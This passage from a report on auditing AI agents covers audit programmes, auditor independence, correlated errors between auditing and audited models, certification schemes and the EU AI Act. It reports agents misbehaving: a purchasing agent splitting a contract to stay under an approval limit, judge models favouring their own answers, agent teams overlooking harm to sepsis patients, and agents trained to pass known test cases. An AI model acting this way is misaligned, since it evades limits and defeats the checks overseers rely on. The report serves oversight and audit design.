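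| Every contract in 2026 had a payment term of 30 to 60 days | Supported | The auditor recalculated all 6,012 contracts and found no invoice without one |
| The agent never revealed its price limit to a supplier | Undecidable | The company deleted email attachments after 90 days |

When a missing record makes a claim undecidable, the auditor should also state in the report who could keep that record in future. If the attachments are missing again next year, the auditor reports the failure to keep them as a separate finding.

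For each finding, the reader needs the rule, what happened, the cause, the consequence, and who will correct it by when. For the scanners, the auditor could write that the agent split a €126,000 purchase into three contracts, that the harness doesn't add up related contracts, and that the company lost a €6,300 discount. The head of procurement has until 31 January to have the harness changed. The auditor would then repeat the test from step 4 rather than accept an email saying the work is done.

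### How this compares with professional guidance

Raji and colleagues divide an audit into five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. During scoping, the auditors review what the system is for and whom it might harm. They then map the people and components involved and interview staff. Next they gather the documents, test the system, and compare the results with the company's declared principles. The last stage ends with a plan for reducing the risks and a summary report, and the company may decide to abandon the system.

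Much of the programme above fits into these stages. Raji and colleagues borrow a method from safety engineering in which auditors list the ways a system could fail, then focus their tests on the likely and severe ones. They also advise against checklists of yes/no questions, because staff can tick the boxes without thinking. It is better to ask how the agent knows which limit applies than whether it has one.

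The main difference is that the 2020 framework applies before launch, when there are no contracts to match with a log and no real rejections to re-perform, so it has no equivalent of steps 5 and 6. It also deliberately leaves open which systems a company should audit. It lets auditors write missing documents themselves, which is reasonable before launch but risky afterwards, because an authority limit that an auditor writes in December cannot show what the agent was allowed to do in June.

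The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) updated its *Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework* in September 2024. The IIA (2024) describes it as principles-based guidance on governance, management and internal audit, with a checklist that auditors should adapt to their organisation. The description mentions generative AI and large language models but not agents. The framework aims for reasonable assurance rather than certainty. *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, a set of training slides from an IIA chapter, connects the institute's general standards to AI. Standard 9.1 requires the head of internal audit to understand the organisation's governance, risk management and controls, and Standard 3.1 requires the audit team to have or obtain the skills it needs. A team that cannot read the harness's code would therefore have to hire or borrow someone who can.

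By August 2026 the institute had added *AI Framework Support Tools*, which IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) describes as a recent addition. The four questionnaires cover board oversight, management's risk assessment and controls, and the audit plan's coverage of AI. The answers are only what people say about a control, which is the weakest kind of audit evidence, so they are most useful for deciding what to test.

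The UK toolkit is meant for teams that build, buy and run AI systems, so it is closer to a control than to an audit programme. A team can avoid each risk, limit it, transfer part of it to someone else, or accept it. Ideally the departmental board also approves how much AI risk the department will take. An auditor could compare the team's list of risks with what happened during the year, and ask who accepted each risk that the team left untreated. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), written for audit committees in the UK public sector, covers planning, deploying and expanding AI.

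KPMG recommends real-time monitoring over retrospective auditing, and wants internal auditors involved from the design phase. Monitoring can stop a bad contract before anyone signs it, but the monitor is another control that management runs, and somebody still has to check whether it works. Early advice is useful too, provided the auditors who helped design a control don't later give assurance on it.

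### How many audit functions do this?

SecurityInformed (2025) reports that in a 2025 survey of 213 internal audit leaders in North America and Europe, only 28% were confident that their teams could audit AI risks effectively. It also reports that 63% of organisations had not defined a formal risk appetite or governance framework for AI. The survey did not count how many auditors had examined an agent, and confidence is a poor measure of ability. Optro, which commissioned the survey and presents it in *Focus on the Future 2026*, also has an interest in showing that auditors need help.

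Gartner (2026) found that 30% of audit departments used AI for audit testing and 60% used it to draft issues, ratings or reports. These figures measure auditors' own use of AI, not how many departments have audited an AI agent.

Staffing may be part of the problem. In a North American survey of 373 internal auditors, 18% said their team shrank in 2025, compared with 11% the year before, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Audit report card*. IFACI's *Agentic AI* (2026), a webinar announcement for internal auditors, still allowed in June 2026 that agents might not be on their audit plan for the year.

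## How independent is the auditor, and can one AI system audit another?

A short-staffed audit team can give some of its checking to AI. Some teams have begun using agents to compare invoices with purchase orders and check approvals, according to an article from the IIA. A team with no ties to the procurement department may still miss what the purchasing agent missed if its own agent runs on the same model.

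*Standards Update Mapping new to old*, a comparison of old and new internal audit standards, quotes a definition of independence as freedom from conditions that threaten unbiased work. This mostly concerns people and money, such as who employs the auditor and whether the auditor gains from a good result. Professional standards for independence were not written with AI auditing in mind, and AI raises two more questions: whether the auditor's software fails on the same cases as the agent, and whether the agent's operator could have altered the evidence.

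### Three grades, of which the lowest counts

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each question.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the agent | What the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Model, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
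| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate firm that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | Signed logs with an outside witness |
| 3 | A firm or regulator that a third party appoints and pays | No AI component, with separate access to the data | Records that protected hardware produces and signs |

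The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. If a regulator appoints an auditor who uses the agent's own model to read the agent's own report, the grades are 3, 0 and 0, so the audit gets 0. If a vendor won't disclose which model it uses, the middle grade can be at most 1. AI may gather evidence at any grade, but a named person has to sign the opinion and be free to withhold it.

### Why nine models can amount to two opinions

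Suppose an agent misses a share p_A of faults and an auditing agent misses a share p_B. The chance that both miss the same fault is

p_A·p_B + ρ·√( p_A(1 − p_A) · p_B(1 − p_B) )

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and, for two agents with equal miss rates, 1 if they always miss the same faults. If each agent misses 10% of duplicate invoices, then out of 1,000 duplicates about 10 get past both agents when ρ is 0, and 50 when ρ is 0.44. When ρ is 1, all 100 that the first agent missed get past the second as well.

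Adding more auditors helps less than one might expect. If every pair has the same correlation, n auditors are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge which of two answers was better. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.44, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.3.

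Agreement among the models was also weak evidence that they were right. In another of Kohli's tests, which asked how two sentences were logically related, the models were wrong 9.1% of the time when all nine agreed, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of these errors may be defensible, because the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and those people often disagreed. Buying from different vendors did not solve the problem either, since the three most strongly correlated pairs all combined models from different companies.

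People also make the same mistakes as one another, but less often than models do. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer current, and none of the tasks was an audit, so 0.44 is only a rough guide to how two agents would perform on invoices.

A company can measure the correlation between its own agents' misses by planting faults in a test environment. If two agents each miss 20 of 200 planted duplicates, chance alone should lead both to miss about two of the same duplicates. If they share 11 misses, ρ is (0.055 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.5, and the second agent catches only 9 of the 20 duplicates the first one missed.

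### A procurement agent audited in three ways

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply their grades to an imaginary agent that matches purchase orders, invoices and delivery records, and flags exceptions for people to investigate. Two of the faults they consider are a duplicate invoice with altered payee details and an operator rewriting the log of exceptions afterwards. The percentages below are the chance, under the model, that an audit finds and reports a fault the agent missed.

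| Audit | Grades | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The agent reports on its own work | 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 0% |
| B. Internal audit uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 0% |
| C. An outside firm uses another vendor's model, ordinary matching code and tamper-evident records | 2, 3, 3 | 90% | 90% |

Configuration A has no second reviewer, so the audit adds nothing. In B, the second agent will probably overlook the same duplicate, and the rewritten log looks like any other log. In C, ordinary code finds every duplicate, and any change to the log breaks its cryptographic protection. The figures for C are 90% rather than 100% because Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that a firm paid by the company it audits reports only 90% of what it finds.

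None of these percentages is a measurement. The 5.9% comes from three assumptions:

- each agent misses 10% of faults;
- 90% of those misses have a cause that both agents share, so the second agent catches only 9.9% of what the first one missed;
- the internal team reports 60% of what its agent finds, and 0.6 × 9.9% is 5.9%.

When Ghanem and Al-Bander changed the last two assumptions within a range they considered plausible, the result varied from 2.0% to 15.7%. The 0% for the rewritten log does not depend on these numbers, but it does depend on there being no independent record of the original entries.

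The model also leaves out anything the human auditors find themselves, since they only decide whether to report what their agent found. The 5.9% therefore describes what a second agent adds, and doesn't apply to an audit like the one in the previous section, where the auditor's script recalculates every contract.

### Is the lowest grade the right summary?

The argument for counting only the lowest grade is that one weakness is enough to get an undeserved clean report. An auditor under pressure can sign anything, an auditing model with the same blind spot as the agent misses the fault, and altered records can support whatever the operator wants to claim. I find this convincing as an argument against averaging the grades, which lets a prestigious auditor make up for worthless evidence.

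It is less convincing as an argument for using the lowest grade in particular. For each of the 64 possible combinations of grades, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated how well an audit with those grades would catch the fault it was worst at catching. Compared with that figure, the average grade overstated the audit's quality in 92% of combinations, the lowest grade in 27%, and the product of the three grades in 16%. The product also ranked the audits slightly better, though it understated their quality more often. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the lowest grade partly because it is easy to read and points to the weakest part of the audit.

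Ghanem and Al-Bander also acknowledge that a 2 on one scale may not be worth the same as a 2 on another. Audits with an overall grade of 1, the lowest of their three grades, had between a 0% and a 51.6% chance of catching their hardest fault. The 51.6% was for an internal team with grades of 1, 3 and 3, which beat an outside firm with grades of 2, 2 and 2 (45.8%). But if combining several vendors' models helps less than assumed, the internal team's chance falls to 30.6% and the outside firm does better. An audit report should therefore give all three grades, as Ghanem and Al-Bander require, and nobody should treat the lowest as a pass mark.

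The model has no penalty for false alarms, so an auditor who flagged every invoice would look excellent. The grades also don't measure whether the records are complete, which the auditor has to establish separately.

### Models prefer their own work

An auditing agent often has to judge text, such as the reasons a hiring agent gives for a rejection. Models tend to favour text they wrote themselves. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) describes experiments with medical questions in which every judge model ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked it. Hiding the models' names would have done little to reduce this bias, which fell by about 8% when the researchers revealed which model had written each answer.

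*Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier research that found the preference can extend to text from other models in the judge's family, even after adjusting for quality. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simpler mechanism that can produce the same result. If a judge and the model it is grading make the same mistake, the judge marks the wrong answer as correct. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same provider, and underrated models that were more accurate. A cheaper, less accurate auditing model could thus flag an agent's correct decisions as errors.

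*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) examines the same bias in recruitment. If the hiring agent gives higher scores to CVs that its own model helped write, an auditing agent built on that model may not flag the scores. An auditor can test for this by having two different models polish the same CV and comparing the scores the hiring agent gives each version.

### Diffusion of responsibility among agents

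A company might divide an audit among several agents, with one checking prices, another approvals and a third the log. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues found in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) that such teams can overlook problems a single agent would have dealt with.

In the main experiment, agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. The researchers compared one agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation,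 Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A company can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from how the team did on a different task.

Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The teams tested the finished software less often, noticed harm to patients less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, although the link was weaker for the news task. The researchers had another Claude model identify the behaviours in the transcripts, so this finding depends on one AI system judging another.

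Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one agent responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any part of the software. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and did not test audits. Still, a company that uses several auditing agents should make one of them responsible for comparing all the results, and a person responsible for the conclusion. Otherwise the agent that checks prices may notice that a contract lacks an approval but not report it, because approvals are another agent's task.

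### What an internal team can and cannot do

An internal audit team can improve two of the three grades while staying in-house. It can use ordinary code or people for the most important checks and another vendor's model for the rest, and it can insist on records that the procurement department cannot alter. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, an internal team that does this very well finds and reports 60% of the duplicate invoices the agent missed, compared with 8.9% for an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the direction is plausible because an AI model has the same blind spots whichever company uses it.

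Even people and ordinary code are not completely independent of the agent. A script that reads the same incomplete export as the agent will miss the same invoices. If the person who wrote the script and the person who configured the agent misread the purchasing policy in the same way, the script and the agent will produce the same wrong answer. An auditor and an agent can also fail on the same cases because those cases are hard. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment in which 27 versions of a program, written independently from one specification, failed together far more often than chance would explain.

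An internal audit team always works for the company it audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander give internal audit a 1 for control, the same as any second team in the company. This seems harsh for a team that reports to the board, but the scale has no score between 1 and the one for an outside firm. The board can reasonably rely on such a team, but a rejected applicant or a regulator has less reason to, since the company pays the team's salaries and decides whether to publish its findings.

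### Who pays the outside auditor

Hiring an outside auditor is only a partial solution if the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence comes from pollution audits, not AI audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the existing system, plants hired their own auditors, and 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many audits cost less than taking the measurements would have.

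For half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants reduced their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people. The experiment cannot show which change mattered most. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment and repeat checks, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study.

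Auditors of AI systems can also depend on a company for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which is about the leading AI developers, points out that evaluators rely on those companies' goodwill for access to their systems and sometimes for funding. It also cites the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if the work is unpaid.

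Existing rules do not fully deal with this. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises an evaluators' association whose independence standard overlooks recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, and cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out that a White House accord of September 2026 asks AI developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators but does not define independence. The accord does leave that gap, although Desai's firm sells such audits and would probably benefit from stricter rules.

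In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists proposes a US federal body that would accredit auditors, pay them from industry fees and assign them to companies. This resembles the Gujarat system, but nobody has tried it for AI. Meanwhile, a company can copy parts of it. The board's audit committee, rather than the head of procurement, could choose the audit firm and fix the fee before the work starts. The committee could also pay a second firm to repeat a random fifth of the tests, without telling the first firm which ones.

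## What does a certificate for an AI agent prove?

A vendor selling a hiring agent may offer the buyer a certificate instead of letting the buyer's auditor examine the agent. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product, organisation or management system meets a published standard. Some bodies also certify people. What the certificate proves depends on what the certifier examined:

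- **A management system.** The vendor has procedures for governing its AI and follows them.
- **A product.** One version of the agent met certain criteria at the time of the examination.
- **A person's competence.** Somebody has the required training or experience and passed an exam. For example, PECB, a company that certifies professionals, awards the titles of Lead Auditor and Lead Implementer for ISO/IEC 42001, the main standard for AI management systems.

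A vendor could employ three certified lead auditors and hold a management system certificate even if no one outside the company had tested its hiring agent.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the vendor's procedures

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation governs the AI it develops or uses. The certifier reads documents, interviews staff and samples records to check whether the organisation meets these requirements. As with other ISO management system standards, a certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit every year.

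The standard does not set a minimum impact ratio or a maximum error rate. Suppose a vendor's procedure requires a bias test before each release, the test finds an impact ratio of 0.7, and a manager records the reasons for accepting the risk. The vendor could probably keep its certificate, because it assessed the risk and documented its decision. The certificate may also cover only one office or product line, so an auditor should read the scope statement first.

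A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), sets rules for certifiers on impartiality, conflicts of interest and auditor competence. According to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), these rules add to the general ones for certifiers of management systems because this new market needs its own competence criteria. The accountancy body ICAEW says the skills an AI auditor needs include technical AI skills, auditing, ethics, law and knowledge of the client's industry.

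The companion standard also gives national accreditation bodies a basis for checking certifiers. A buyer should look for that accreditation, because unaccredited certifiers can also issue certificates. Even an accredited certifier depends on fees from the companies it certifies. Ghanem and Al-Bander, whose independence grades appear in the previous section, find that ISO/IEC 42006 regulates who controls the auditor but does not address whether the auditor's AI shares a model with the agent or whether someone could have altered the evidence.

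### AIUC-1 and the agent itself

AIUC-1 is a certification scheme for AI agents, launched in 2025 by a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). It has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The security executive Lenny Zeltser describes the scheme in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

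AIUC first helps the vendor correct any gaps in its policies and technology, according to Schellman, one of the scheme's audit firms. AIUC then tests the agent for problems such as invented facts, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and obedience to instructions hidden in incoming text. Finally, an audit firm examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, with technical tests at least every three months (Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a vendor's page). CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists bias and deception among the problems that outside testers must look for each quarter. LRQA, a certification company that offers related services, says certified companies' agents go through thousands of adversarial simulations a quarter.

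An AIUC-1 certificate is much better evidence about a hiring agent than a management system certificate, but its value depends on what the vendor submitted. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. A vendor could certify the part of its product that answers applicants' questions and leave out the part that scores their CVs. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society. He advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

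AIUC has several roles that might conflict. It writes the standard, helps vendors prepare, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and accredits the audit firms, which the vendors choose. It also sells insurance to certified companies. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and many ratings were too generous.

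### What insurance adds

AIUC's founders reply that strict testing is in their interest because they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. But *AIUC-1 Explained*, an article by the security vendor Mindgard, reports that AIUC earns commission on a partner insurer's policies and does not carry the full risk. If so, the founders' argument is weaker, because the insurer has more reason than AIUC to want difficult tests, and AIUC also earns more when more policies are sold.

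An insurer needs something like certification to set a price. Suppose the purchasing agent conducts 20,000 negotiations a year and a failure costs €2,000 on average. After 300 clean tests, the failure rate could still be 1%, so the insurer might have to pay €400,000 a year for 200 failures. After 5,000 clean tests, the upper limit is 0.06%, or €24,000 for 12 failures. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real negotiations, but adversarial simulations are deliberately different, so the insurer would also want the agent's claims history.

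AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist expects insurance to improve AI as it improved other products. His examples include electrical safety tests that grew out of the insurance industry and crash tests developed by car insurers (Fortune, 2025). The comparison fits the purchasing agent fairly well, because someone will notice the bill for an unauthorised €80,000 contract. It fits the hiring agent less well, because wrongly rejected applicants usually never find out and make no claim. The insurer therefore loses nothing and has little reason to demand better decisions.

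### The EU AI Act's self-assessment

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a provider puts a high-risk system on the market or into use. For employment systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without an outside examiner, or "notified body" (European Commission's *Article 43*). Auditors can check the current wording in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked version of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which shows the July 2026 amendments.

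The provider of the hiring agent has three things to check, listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*:

1. Its quality management system meets Article 17 of the Act.
2. The technical documentation shows that the agent meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
3. The design process and the plan for monitoring the agent in use match that documentation.

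The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking. On a hiring agent, this mark means the provider says the agent complies. An authority can investigate later, but nobody outside the provider has to examine the agent beforehand. An employer that built its own hiring agent would be assessing itself. The purchasing agent needs no such assessment as long as it buys only from companies.

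#### The state of the European standards

Providers can use harmonised standards to show that they comply with the law. Once the Commission is satisfied that a standard reflects the law, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Systems that follow the standard then have a presumption of conformity (European Commission's *General FAQ*), so an authority that disagrees has to show that they do not comply.

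| Standard | Subject | State |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | The provider's quality management | Published in July 2026, harmonised since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft, sent out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for May 2027 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging, as an international standard | Still a final draft when prEN 18229-1 cited it in May 2026 |

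*EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, presents EN 18286 as the first standard to support the Act. Older articles use its draft name, prEN 18286. The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert gives the date it took effect as a harmonised standard.

EN 18286 mainly supports compliance with Article 17, so following it does not create a presumption that the hiring agent itself is accurate or keeps adequate logs. The October 2025 draft, available in part through CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has clauses on suppliers, changes to AI systems, monitoring after launch and serious incidents, and an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. A vendor with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can therefore reuse some of its work, but the certificate alone does not give it the presumption of conformity.

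The logging standard matters more for reconstructing a decision. The May 2026 draft of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* defines traceability under the Act as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was working. The reconstruction must let the provider or an authority verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An auditor needs more than that, because the logs could prove that the right version of the hiring agent screened an applicant without showing whether it read her CV correctly.

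The draft is stricter in other respects. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the logs must last until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. This could help a rejected applicant after the job has gone to someone else, but only if the vendor classifies her loss as irreversible. The draft also requires logs of events that may indicate a substantial modification, such as a change that makes the agent unsuitable for its approved purpose.

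The standards bodies are under pressure to finish. In October 2025 they decided that a draft with a positive result at the comment stage could skip the final vote, and that any comments would be left for the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). EN 18286 appears to have had a final vote anyway. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters because a presumption of conformity gives these standards legal weight.

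### Assurance plans in the UK and US

The UK government's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance focuses on auditors. The government planned to convene a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills auditors need, and announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. These measures could make auditors more competent, but they would not certify any agent. The government's separate risk toolkit for public bodies calls for testing by people independent of the project team. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the toolkit does not specify how independent the testers must be.

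In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on standards for AI agents in early 2026, covering their security and ability to work together. NIST writes guidance and does not certify agents. In its draft on evaluating AI, which Zhao examined, NIST acknowledges that benchmarks often measure a stand-in for what people want to know.

Zhao also examined a draft on agent authorisation from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft lists seven fields that an audit record must contain, including the action requested but not the details that determine its effect. An agent's log could meet this minimum by recording that the agent asked to sign a contract, without recording the price. A certificate based on the draft would therefore be poor evidence that an auditor could check compliance with the €50,000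 limit.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the paper on leading AI developers, proposes four assurance levels for how much confidence an audit justifies. They range from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous verification that could withstand deception by the developer. The paper recommends the first level as a starting point and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Similar levels for agents would help buyers distinguish a certificate based on documents from one based on regular tests with deep access. Vendors' certificates for hiring agents do not normally state an assurance level.

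### Would a certificate have caught the hiring agent's failures?

The hiring agent and similar systems failed in several ways described in earlier sections. Nobody has applied these certification schemes to such cases, so the table gives the most likely result based on what each scheme examines. It assumes that the vendor holds the certificate and the employer only deploys the system.

| Failure | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | EU self-assessment |
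|---|---|---|---|
| An impact ratio of 0.67 for finance jobs, hidden by pooling | Only if the vendor's procedures require separate ratios | Perhaps, if the bias tests cover finance jobs | Perhaps, if the provider tests each type of job |
| Identical CVs get different scores | Unlikely | Perhaps, if testers repeat the same case | It should, because the Act requires consistent performance |
| The agent skips 140 scanned CVs | Unlikely | Only if the tests include scans | Only if the provider anticipated scans |
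| The employer raises the pass mark from 5 to 6 | No | No, unless the certificate covers the employer's settings | No, unless the provider tested both pass marks |
| The vendor changes the model and nobody repeats the tests | Perhaps, at the next yearly audit | Probably, within three months | Only if the provider follows its own procedure for changes |
| A recruiter approves each rejection in six seconds | No | No | No, although the provider must make oversight possible |

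AIUC-1 is best at detecting failures that a tester can provoke from outside. None of the schemes is good at detecting failures that begin with the employer's own settings, applicants or staff, because the certifier examines the vendor. An employer could seek ISO/IEC 42001 certification for its own organisation, but the audit might reveal that nobody has to approve a change to the pass mark without showing how the change affected women or older applicants. The vendor's tests can also be sound but not apply to the employer's applicants, as with the reference group that pymetrics used.

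An auditor can use a certificate to decide where to start. If AIUC-1 testers tried thousands of malicious messages on the vendor's agent last month, the auditor can check the scope and results, rerun a sample, and spend more time on the pass mark and the recruiter. The auditor still has to compare impact ratios by position and search for skipped applications.

### Is certification worth having?

The best argument for certification is that most buyers cannot test an agent properly themselves. A firm with 40 employees has no one who could write a thousand adversarial messages, but it and the vendor's other customers could all use the results of one competent examination. Without a certificate, the firm would probably rely on the vendor's sales presentation.

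Standards also spread useful practices. A vendor that has never kept a change history or named anyone to handle incidents may start doing both because a certifier asks. These practices make a later audit easier, even if the certificate proves little about the agent's decisions.

Certification is hardest to defend when buyers treat the certificate as proof of good behaviour. Certifiers tend to examine procedures because they are easier to check than decisions. The vendor also chooses and pays the certifier, and can switch to a more lenient one next year. In the Gujarat pollution experiment, researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, but none of the schemes above does both.

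Evidence on the results of certification is lacking. Manimbo and Sigman (2026), in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*, report a surge of interest in ISO/IEC 42001, but their firm, Schellman, sells the certification, and they do not say how many certificates exist. For AIUC-1, LRQA names UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs as early adopters, and Sensiba lists itself and five other audit firms in the scheme. These sources show that a market exists, but they do not show how many agents in use have a certificate.

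No published study appears to compare the behaviour of certified and uncertified agents. A fair comparison would be difficult, because careful vendors may be more likely to seek certification and would have better agents even without it. Researchers could test the same agents before and after certification on cases that neither the vendor nor the certifier had seen. Until someone does, the claim that certification improves agents rests on analogies with cars and electrical appliances.

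I think certification is worth paying for when it includes repeated tests of the agent and the buyer can read the results. A management system certificate is a reasonable minimum to expect of a vendor, but it isn't enough reason for a company to let an agent reject applicants without further checks.

### What should happen when the agent changes

A certificate for a product covers one version, and an agent may change many times before the certificate expires. Making the certificate lapse whenever the agent changes would be impractical. The purchasing agent in the earlier example changed 15 times in a year, and an AIUC-1 certificate takes four to ten weeks to obtain, according to Fin. Even at four weeks each, 15 recertifications would take 60 weeks, so the agent would never be certified for long. Vendors might also delay security fixes to avoid losing their certificates.

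A better rule would depend on what changed. If the vendor edited the instructions, it could rerun the certifier's automated tests the same day. A new model, tool or purpose would suspend the certificate until the certifier had examined the agent. AI CERTs, a training company, reports that the safety-testing firm UL may suspend its certificates for other products after they change.

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that the provider planned for in the original assessment don't count. A provider could plan for "regular model updates" and then argue that replacing the model that scores applicants needs no new assessment. An auditor should ask for the list of planned changes and for the tests that showed the agent would still comply after them.

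Any such rule also works only if someone notices the change. The certifier could require the vendor by contract to report changes and, where the model allows it, run the output check described earlier.

#### Continuous testing

Frequent tests shorten the time a new fault goes unnoticed. Suppose the hiring agent rejects 400 applicants every working day and a model update makes it misread some CVs. If the update could come at any time, the next test is on average half a testing interval away. With yearly tests, the agent would make about 52,000 rejections over 130 working days before the next test. With quarterly tests it would make about 13,000 over 32 days, and with weekly tests about 1,000.

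Weekly testing works only if the tests can detect the agent's faults. If the tests contain no two-column CVs, they will not show that the agent fails to read them. A vendor that sees the same test cases each time can also train its agent to pass them, so the certifier should keep some cases secret and replace them regularly. The employer still has to monitor its own applicants' results, because the certifier does not have them.

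#### Public registers

A public register lets a buyer check that a certificate is genuine and has not expired. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, runs a register called STAR, where companies already listed can now display an AIUC-1 mark (Cloud Security Alliance). The AI Act also provides for a public EU database in which providers register high-risk systems such as the hiring agent.

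An auditor needs to know which agent, model version and tools the certifier examined, and when, so a mark beside a company's name is not enough. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that audit records state whether an observation was complete, which population it covered, and what the auditor left out and why. A register entry that followed this proposal might read "2,000 invented applications for office jobs, no scanned CVs, and no data from real applicants". An employer hiring warehouse staff would see that the tests did not cover its jobs.

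The register should also list suspensions, withdrawals and failed tests. If it showed only current certificates, it would be as flattering as New York's published bias audits, because a vendor that failed with two certifiers and passed with a third would look the same as one that passed the first time.
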